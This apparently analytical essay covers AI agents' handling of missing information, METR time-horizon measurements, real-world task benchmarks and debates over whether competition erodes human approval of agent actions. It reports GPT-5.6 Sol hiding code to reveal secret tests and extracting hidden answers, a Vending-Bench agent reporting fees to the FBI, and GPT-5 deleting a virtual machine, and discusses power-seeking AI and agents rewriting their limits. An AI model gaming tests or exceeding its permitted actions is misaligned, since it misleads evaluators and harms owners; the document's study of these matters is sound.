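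Nobody could have guessed some of the rules exactly, such as a limit of three steps for turning off a tap. Others were common sense, such as washing a bowl before putting food in it. The test is small and the models it used are old and mostly lightweight, so the near-zero scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the newer models that Huang and colleagues tested also broke unstated rules. Writing the rules down is an easy remedy, although it works only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

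### What the other side keeps to itself

In a negotiation, somebody often has a reason to hide the missing fact. Suppose an agent is buying an item worth £80 to the agent's owner. The seller has a secret minimum price, which the agent believes is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100. The agent can make one final offer of £x. The seller accepts with probability x/100, so the expected gain in pounds is (80 − x) × x/100. An offer of £40 gives the highest expected gain, £16.

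If the agent knew the seller's minimum, it could offer exactly that amount whenever the minimum was below £80, and would gain £32 on average. Not knowing the minimum halves that gain. It also prevents a sale whenever the minimum is between £40 and £80, which is half of the cases in which a sale would benefit both sides.

The company's own files would help only if they contained the seller's past prices. Asking the seller for its minimum price doesn't solve the problem either, since the seller gains by overstating it. Real negotiations usually last several rounds, in which the buyer learns from the seller's refusals but also reveals information through its own offers. The poker programs faced hidden cards with known odds, whereas a buyer's agent has to guess even the range of possible prices. Cicero's success at Diplomacy shows that an AI system can bargain well without seeing the other players'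 plans, at least in a game with fixed rules.

### Hiring people to look

Agents usually get missing information by searching files, calling connected services or asking their users. If the information is in the physical world, they may need someone to go and look. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes RentAHuman, a start-up through which agents can book people for jobs such as photographing a school building or reporting on the food at a new restaurant. One user's agent reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. The essay relies on cases like these and doesn't show how common the practice is.

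Hiring people in this way could give agents some tacit knowledge, since an agent could pay a packer to explain why boxes arrive broken. But it also takes time from people who never agreed to use the agent. If each restaurant call took two minutes, the staff spent a total of more than two and a half hours answering one person's question. An agent that counts only its owner's time in c in the calculation above will ask strangers far too often.

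Agents that seek out missing information can also intrude on people's privacy. An agent with access to its owner's messages can work out which friends and colleagues know what, and who replies fastest. Bhatt imagines one that needs its owner's Social Security number while the owner is in a meeting, and phones the owner's mother to get it. Anyone who broke into such an agent could use the same contacts to deceive people. European data-protection law requires an organisation to notify people when it obtains their data indirectly, but Bhatt argues that no law yet covers bystanders profiled by someone else's agent.

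He proposes that agents log every question they ask a person, and that operators cap the number per hour. He also wants developers to remain liable when an agent asks somebody to confirm a decision. The log seems easy to justify, but an agent that reaches the cap has to stop or guess, and models already guess too often.

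## How well do agents do long, open-ended work?

Agents now finish much longer jobs than they did a year ago, even though a wrong guess does more damage in a long job, where every later step may build on it. By November 2026, the best agents could often complete programming tasks that take a skilled person days, if a computer could check the result. They do much worse when a person has to judge the quality of the work.

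### Measuring work in human hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a job an AI model can do. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Specialists in programming, machine learning and computer security do the tasks as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

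P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of under ten minutes.

METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours" that spring, but its horizon at 80 per cent success was only 3 hours 6 minutes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a model which fails half the time is not reliable, and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 per cent. Extrapolating a curve through the two Mythos figures gives 99 per cent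 success on tasks of about four minutes. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure reliability that high, but the extrapolation shows that a 16-hour horizon is little assurance to an owner who can't tolerate mistakes.

Estimates of long time horizons are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the times humans need for those tasks are more often guesses, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in the suite. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that David Rein, also of METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR warns that values above 16 hours from this suite are unreliable. The estimates also change with the tasks used. METR's estimate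 for GPT-5 rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite in January.

METR replaced the chart on 20 November with a new analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new tasks make it hard to say how much of the rise since the spring comes from better models.

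### Why long jobs go wrong

An agent that usually succeeds at short tasks can still fail at almost all long ones, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that an agent gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step ruins the job. It then has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of completing a ten-step job, a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a hundred-step job, and less than a 1 per cent chance of completing a 500-step job.

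An agent does better than this if it can notice and repair its mistakes. If it errs on one step in a hundred but repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting harm, and it completes the hundred-step job about 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of success falls to 37 per cent only when the job reaches a thousand steps. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But an agent can only repair a mistake that it notices and can still undo. A failed software test reveals a problem at once, whereas a badly chosen supplier may look fine for months.

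METR's results also suggest that the steps are far from independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3 per cent of the tasks. Some tasks evidently contain something the model can't do however often it tries, while others contain nothing difficult for it. Longer tasks are harder partly because they are more likely to include such an obstacle. Running an agent again is therefore a poor remedy, and its owner would do better to find out which kinds of work it can't do.

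### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. Real work is often messier. Lee points out that office tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

To measure how much this matters, the 2025 paper rated its longer tasks on 16 messiness factors, such as whether a mistake was irreversible, whether the environment changed on its own, whether resources were limited and whether the agent had to look for information it hadn't been given. After allowing for task length, each additional factor lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. But agents improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks. If that pattern continues, agents will become able to do messy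 work, though later than tidy work.

However, the tasks covered only the tidy end of the scale, averaging about 3 factors out of 16 and never having more than 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from such unrealistic tasks about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He quotes the paper's own list of differences from real work, which includes that the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with and that few of them punish mistakes. His conclusion goes too far, because plenty of real programming resembles METR's tasks, but his criticism is much stronger against anyone who takes a 16-hour horizon to mean that AI can do two days of a manager's work.

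Work can also pass automatic tests and still be unusable. In August 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was ready to merge, because of missing documentation, missing tests or poor code quality. Even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of an experienced developer's time, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken.

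That model is now very old, but a larger comparison in 2026 found a smaller gap of the same kind. METR asked maintainers of three software projects to review code that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the test's automated grading, even after METR allowed for them sometimes rejecting good human code too. Agents had improved a good deal by then, and neither study let them respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would.

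A capable agent can also exploit the scoring. In June, METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the result depended heavily on how cheating was counted. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Counting these runs as successes would inflate the horizon, but counting them as failures might understate what the model could have done without cheating. METR's account reports the cheating plainly, although OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it.

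For its November update, METR gave AI models some tasks that require judgement. One was to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's own researchers considered none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training may explain part of this, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each answer. Developers can therefore use it to improve models' coding and mathematics more easily than their choice of research direction. But some of the failures could reflect missing context rather than poor judgement, since METR staff know exactly what they want from a test and a model asked to design one may not.

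### Can money replace a good idea?

Open-ended work can be hard even when it's scored automatically. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, so software can measure every improvement. Between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money.

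METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, for each further 1 per cent of speed. It based this on interviews and an AI model's estimates. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an already highly tuned version. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4 per cent.

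The agents were still cheaper for small budgets. METR calls the budget above which people become better value the "expenditure horizon" and estimated it at between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and the agents started after volunteers had already found the easy improvements. The volunteers spent much of their time on ideas that failed, so being able to abandon a bad idea early may matter as much as being able to write code. METR has since used a version of the speedrun as one of five difficult tasks for testing a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

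### What happens inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how agents performed on real tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, it reports, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that would take four to eight hours.

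Success rates fell less with task length than a simple calculation of compounding errors would suggest. If every step carried the same risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46 per cent would become about 21 per cent. The type of work affected success more than length did. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others relayed by the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

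| Type of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Even within programming and research, an agent may be dependable at one type of task and fail most of the time at another. The types also differ in length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of type. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The rise from 23 to 46 per cent understates the progress if they handed over harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

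In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that the METR chart badly exaggerates what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that METR's chart implies horizons 33 and 41 times longer. The 16-minute figure already allows for vague or impossible requests and for broken tools.

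Part of that gap comes from how Naam makes the comparison. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives nearly nine hours, a length METR had not measured for any model at 80 per cent success before its November update. Naam estimated it from newer models' scores on a general index of AI ability. Mythos Preview's measured time of 3 hours 6 minutes is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI used in October. Naam also notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders METR times, so a task that METR counts as three hours might take an OpenAI researcher only 20 minutes. METR similarly compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers without prior knowledge of the project.

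The numbers may therefore conflict less than they seem to, but for practical purposes they still support Naam's view. An employer will compare an agent with staff who know the job. By that standard, agents are reliable only on tasks that would take those staff minutes, even in AI research, where both the agents and their users are unusually good.

### Tests closer to ordinary jobs

Most agent tests don't cover ordinary jobs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 test collections to the occupations in O\*NET. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6 per cent of American jobs. The researchers classed 88 per cent of management work as digital, yet only 1.4 per cent of the test examples involved management. For legal work the figures were 70 and 0.3 per cent. The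 tests mostly required getting information and working with computers, and rarely involved dealing with other people.

Wang and colleagues think that developers favour areas where instructions are easy to write and answers easy to check. This makes overall progress hard to judge, since gains could be rapid on most published tests but slow in most occupations. Language models did the classifying, though human checks agreed with them about nine times out of ten. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, at areas such as computer use and self-driving. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

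AI models can match people on short computer tasks and still fail most longer ones. The best model in the original *OSWorld* experiments scored about 12 per cent. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 72.7 per cent on a corrected version of the test, level with people. *OSWorld 2.0*, a harder test with longer tasks, appeared in June 2026, and at launch agents fully completed only 20.6 per cent of them. That figure may not last, given how much scores rose on the first test.

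The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of the projects. Agents often delivered incomplete or damaged files, or work that looked amateurish. Those agents are now several generations old. Many of the projects also call for visual skills that language models have been slow to acquire, so the score doesn't only measure how well agents handle long jobs. The index is still a useful check on results from tests that software can mark.

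Running a business is harder to divide into tasks, because each decision affects the next. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried, but it sold nothing in its worst run. The failures typically began with a minor mistake, such as wrongly concluding that a delivery had arrived. One agent decided that its business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. It had ample opportunity to recover but kept building on its mistake.

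Anthropic tried the same idea with real customers in the spring of 2025, when it let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. By December, newer models and better tools had largely stopped the losses, though staff could still persuade the agent to consider bad deals. Tests with predictable simulated customers would not have revealed that weakness. Competitors or fraudsters would test an agent harder than colleagues playing tricks for fun.

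### Two rejected papers and half a million lines of code

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results on one of the papers. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may judge somebody else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the study distinguishes between carrying out a piece of work and producing a result that an expert would accept, which most programming tests combine.

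The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, looks like evidence on the other side. In 2026, AI agents working under one engineer ported its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading that many lines at one per second would have taken the engineer thirteen and a half hours every day, so a person can't have checked the work line by line. The project could not have moved that fast if a human had needed to approve each step.

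Unlike most other large jobs, a port starts with a working program that shows almost everything the new one should do. Bun also had a large collection of automatic tests. If the two versions behave differently, the agent can tell that it has made a mistake and try again. The old version keeps working in the meantime, so setbacks do little harm. The engineer could also judge the overall design without having to define the goal from scratch.

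The job was also shorter, in METR's sense, than its size suggests. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since different people could solve them separately. Much of a port can be divided in the same way, with many agents translating different files at once, although somebody still has to make the pieces fit together. The researchers' questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were harder to split up, because an early choice of method affected everything after it.

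Other work could gain some of these advantages. A company moving its accounts to new software can compare the old and new totals, and a legal department can check a contract against a list of required clauses. But an agent asked why a shop's returns have risen has no earlier answer to compare with its own. If it changes the packaging in November, returns may rise anyway as people send back Christmas presents, and the manager may have to wait until spring to learn whether the agent was right.

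## Do competition and cost push users to loosen constraints?

A manager who can't tell quickly whether an agent was right has good reason to check its work. But checking takes time, and a competitor may skip it. Some writers argue that competitive pressure will gradually remove most limits on AI systems, whatever their owners intend. The argument is convincing where mistakes do little harm and delays do a lot, as in much programming, but weak where one mistake would do more harm than months of delay for checking.

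### Why advice may lose to action

The argument began as a reply to a proposal for making AI safe. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver. An agent would work out the route and then drive it. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that tools of this kind will lose out to agents. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

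1. People want things done, and advice is only a substitute.
2. As AI gets faster, a person who must approve each step increasingly sets the pace of the whole job.
3. A system that chooses what to look at and how long to think reaches better answers than one that must work with whatever it is given.
4. Markets and armies reward speed and better answers.
5. Therefore agents will displace tools unless they are considerably worse, and the pressure to give them more freedom will persist.

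The claim about pace rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If checking takes up a share h of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the job by a factor of at most 1/h. In Gwern's example of a high-frequency trading firm, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the rest can make the firm at most twice as fast. In METR's 2025 test on real software projects, finishing off the agent's code took about a third of the time the whole task needed, so even an agent that wrote it instantly would have made a developer only about three times faster. Skipping this step would have removed the cap but left the project with code that its maintainers couldn't use.

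Gwern also argues that human checks eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human mainly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess suits the argument unusually well, though, because the program has complete information about the board and the rules. A shop manager often has information that an agent lacks, such as which supplier is about to close, so a manager's check can stay useful even when the agent reasons better.

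The claim about better answers is less obvious. Suppose a warehouse switched to a weaker box at some point during 1,000 consecutive batches of orders, and everything packed since then has tended to break. An agent that chooses which batches to inspect can start in the middle and halve the range each time, finding the change in ten inspections. An adviser given ten randomly chosen batches would still have about 170 candidates left on average. Gwern cites similar mathematical results, in which the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy if the learner can choose the examples.

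But the warehouse agent only had to read the records, so it needed free access to them but no permission to change them. The same is true of many of Gwern's other examples, such as programs that decide which part of an image to examine or which data to train on. AlphaGo started from records of human games and became much stronger by playing against itself, and none of those moves affected anything outside the game. This part of the argument therefore gives owners a strong reason to loosen limits on information and computing time, but a much weaker reason to let agents make payments without approval.

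Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. Current agents often haven't. In tests by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake.

### The incentive to deploy planners

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a related argument about much more powerful systems. He has in mind AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what it could do with more power. His case that people will have strong incentives to build and use such systems can be put like this:

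1. Many valuable jobs, such as selling a product or running an experiment, require somebody to make plans and carry them out in a complicated world.
2. AI systems that can plan, and that understand the world broadly, will do these jobs better than systems that can't.
3. Whoever deploys such a system gets much of the profit or power, while other people bear much of the risk.
4. Anyone who holds back for safety may fall behind a rival who doesn't.
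5. Therefore many people will want to deploy these systems, and some will do so despite doubts about their safety.

Carlsmith adds that planning might arise without anyone asking for it, either because training one general planner is the cheapest way to automate many jobs or because planning emerges in a system trained for something else. He puts most weight on usefulness, and would find it reassuring if planners were not especially useful. By 2026, the companies' behaviour supported his emphasis on usefulness. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, notes that developers are trying to build agents because their users want them.

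Carlsmith acknowledges weak points in his argument. People have often claimed that a task requires some human ability, and then a machine has done it another way. A company could also split up even long-term strategy. One system might generate plans, another predict their effect on earnings, a third judge whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divide the chosen plan into tasks. People could do some of these steps, which would keep a check on the rest. Carlsmith thinks this could work, but he expects pressure to remove the people as the other parts get faster.

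He doesn't treat a race as inevitable either. Drug companies gain a great deal from being first, yet they don't compete by abandoning safety, possibly because customers, regulators and the courts make that too expensive. The premise about rivals therefore depends on whether a careless company can keep its gains. Even if the whole argument is right, it concerns whether people deploy planning agents, not how many approvals they keep, since a company can use a very capable planner and still have a person approve every payment.

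### The price of an approval

Whether an owner should keep approving an agent's actions depends on what each approval costs and what it prevents. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, review takes 100 minutes a day. At £30 an hour, that costs £50 a day, or 25p per action.

Let e be the share of actions that are wrong, L the cost of a wrong action that goes ahead, d the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one check. Review pays for itself when

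d × e × L > c

If the reviewer catches every mistake and each would cost £50, review breaks even when one action in 200 is wrong, which is one mistake a day. If mistakes are rarer than that, the owner saves money by skipping review. The table gives the break-even cost of a mistake for other error rates. Its last column uses the refusal rate from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

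| Wrong actions | Reviewer catches all | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £25 | £50 | £184 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £250 | £500 | £1,838 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £2,500 | £5,000 | £18,382 |

Under the formula, the number of actions doesn't affect whether a check is worth its cost. An agent that took 2,000 actions a day would need more than 16 hours of checking, but it would also make ten times as many mistakes, so each check would be worth as much as before. Checks stop being worth their cost mainly because agents become more reliable or reviewers become less attentive. Speed matters when work loses value while it waits, because the cost of the delay is added to c. That cost could be thousands of times the reviewer's wages for a trading firm, but it is close to nothing for a monthly report.

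The result changes a great deal if the owner checks only the actions that can't be undone. Suppose four of the 200 actions are irreversible and a mistake in one of those costs £2,000, while a mistake in any of the other 196 costs £10 to put right. One action in 200 is wrong, and the reviewer catches every mistake. Checking everything prevents £49.80 of losses a day and costs £50, so the owner would do very slightly better with no review. Checking only the four irreversible actions prevents £40 of losses a day and costs £1.

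Even a reviewer who caught only 13.6 per cent of those mistakes would prevent £5.44 of losses for that £1. With so few requests, the reviewer would also have time to read them properly. Spending five minutes on each would cost £10 a day and would pay for itself if it caught more than a quarter of the mistakes. An owner who drops 98 per cent of approvals may therefore have better control over the actions that matter.

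This arrangement relies on a person or program sorting the actions correctly. Sending an email is easy to classify as irreversible, but it's harder to spot that an edit to a price list will trigger 10,000 wrong orders overnight.

Owners may also count only their own losses. If customers bear £1,900 of each £2,000 mistake, such an owner will stop checking irreversible actions once fewer than one in 400 is wrong. If the owner counted everyone's losses, the checks would be worth keeping until fewer than one in 8,000 was wrong. Between those two rates, Carlsmith's worry is justified, because dropping the checks benefits the owner but harms everyone else taken together. Laws and insurance can narrow the gap by making the owner pay for customers' losses.

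### Will people adopt agents slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better AI changes working life as quickly as the erosion argument requires. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four stages in which an AI method is invented, built into products, adopted by individual people or firms, and spread through society. They argue that the spread is slow where safety is at stake, that the largest effects will take decades, and that people and organisations will mostly stay in control.

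This challenges the premise that markets promptly reward whoever has the more capable system. A later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes "speed limits" between a new ability and its economic effect. Somebody has to build a product, companies have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, compares this to the electrification of factories, where owners had to reorganise the factory around electric motors to get the full benefit. He also stresses the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably.

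The evidence on adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* is now dated, because it comes from before most people had access to a capable agent. The essay reported that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. oliviahelens quotes these figures in a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. It also disputes that control can suffice if the systems themselves don't share human aims.

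Coding has been closer to what the AI Futures Project would expect. When auto mode became the default in Claude Code, companies that already used the product didn't need to buy anything new or reorganise the office. Adoption and the loosening of constraints can therefore happen at different speeds. A hospital might take ten years to start using an agent and then drop most of its approval requirements within a year, or it might adopt one tomorrow and continue to require approval for everything.

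The two sides disagree less about control than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of decisions where mistakes would do serious harm. The formula above also implies this, since a check is more worthwhile when L is large. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. The two sides disagree mostly about how common such cases are, and about whether owners will judge L correctly before something goes wrong.

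### Is the most autonomous system the most valuable one?

Another reply disputes that people need agents to get most of the value from AI. Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* both Gwern and Carlsmith cite, argues that specialised services will win out economically. Many jobs do need only a specialised service. Translating a text or reading a medical image requires an answer and no further action, and a company that only wants invoices sorted gains nothing by giving the sorting program a web browser.

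The reply is weaker for jobs that need several services. An agent investigating why product returns have risen may need warehouse records and then a supplier's website, and nobody can list in advance everything it will need. Specialised services can still do the individual steps, but somebody or something has to decide which to use next. If an AI system decides, the combination is an agent again, although its owner can inspect the parts separately.

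*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) objects on different grounds, comparing the benefits and risks of agents as people hand over more control. The paper comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and draws on product descriptions, industry surveys and research on agents. It defines five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between set paths, picks tools and their inputs, decides whether to continue, and finally writes and runs new code. The paper finds that some benefits grow along with the risks. For example, an agent that needs less guidance helps its user more, but its mistakes also do more damage because they build on each other. The paper concludes that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits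 and risks.

This is a claim about what people ought to do, so it doesn't refute the premises about incentives. A company can agree that a system is dangerous for the public and still find it profitable. The claim does weaken the view that the erosion of limits is progress, since users may be giving up safety they would have kept if they had understood the risk.

It has also become hard to tell which agents cross the line that Mitchell and colleagues want to draw. They describe a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but the top level of their table requires only that the model create and run new code. Ordinary coding agents do this routinely. If they run inside a sandbox, they fit the table's description but arguably not the definition in the text. The text's definition is more useful, because an agent that writes code in a disposable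 folder is much less dangerous than one that can rewrite its own limits.

### What companies have gained so far

If less constrained agents gave companies a large advantage, it should eventually show up in their accounts. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said they were scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

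Agent use within any one department is still low. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports, from the same survey, that 12 per cent of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI has not grown. It was 39 per cent in the 2025 survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) and only 37 per cent in 2026, although 80 per cent of respondents in 2026 said that AI had made them personally more productive.

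Flat profits are some evidence against strong competitive pressure, but they don't rule it out. Suppose two online shops each save £50 a day by dropping approvals, and both pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. Neither earns more, and neither can bring the approvals back without losing customers to the other. A survey would show no gain in profits, even though competition had led both shops to drop approvals. Profits may also take time to rise, as they did when factories adopted electricity. And the survey counts how many organisations are scaling agents, which doesn't show how much freedom the agents have.

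Tinkoff and colleagues also don't blame human review for the missing profits. One of them, Tara Balakrishnan, says the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. Narayanan and Kapoor hold much the same view. The clearest signs that review slows work down come from programming. In the port of Bun, for example, the engineer could not realistically have read all the new code.

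The survey's "high performers", companies that attribute at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and call its effect significant, were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most departments. But they were also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised actions by AI. This pattern fits selective review better than a general removal of limits. However, only 92 respondents were in this group, they described their own companies, and good management may explain both their wider use of agents and their safeguards.

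Cost can also make companies tighten limits. About a fifth of respondents said running costs had restricted their use of AI, and high performers reported this for coding agents about three times as often as others did. An agent that works unsupervised all night saves its owner's time but may run up a large computing bill. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* cites a June 2025 prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor control of risk. The deadline for that prediction is still a year away.

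### Which limits give way

The argument that competition and cost erode constraints fits work made up of many small actions, where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. Writing code in a disposable copy of a system is the clearest case. Sorting documents and drafting replies for someone else to send are similar. Once the agent is fairly reliable, checking each action takes more work than fixing the occasional mistake, and the reviewer has usually stopped reading carefully.

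Mistakes in high-speed trading can be ruinous, but a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would miss it. Firms can replace approval with another limit, such as a cap on how much the program may buy. Competition then removes the person from each decision, but the program is still constrained.

The argument about speed is weak where decisions are rare and expensive. A company that chooses a new supplier twice a year saves an hour or so by letting an agent sign the contract, and could lose a great deal. ExxonMobil's data-repair agent still needs a supervisor's approval for consequential steps, and speed gives the company little reason to change that, because half a minute's delay does far less harm than a bad repair.

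The hardest cases are where the company saves money and someone else is harmed by the mistakes, as when an agent turns down refund requests or insurance claims. A wrongly refused customer may never complain, so the company may not learn its error rate. In these cases, competition could loosen limits further than customers would accept if asked.

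## When have constraints been kept or tightened again?

The two leading AI developers tightened limits in the second half of 2026 despite competition. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic suspended some of its testing and later delayed its next model. The pauses were short, but some of the restrictions that followed have no end date. Most of the restrictions apply inside the companies, and customers' agents were getting more freedom at the same time.

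A developer's internal limits matter because a model starts acting long before anyone can buy it. During reinforcement learning, the model uses tools on large numbers of tasks, so the developer is the first operator who must decide what it may access. The table lists the main restrictions that the two companies placed on this work.

| 2026 | Restriction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped its advanced models in research from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Lifted case by case; many jobs still paused on 18 August |
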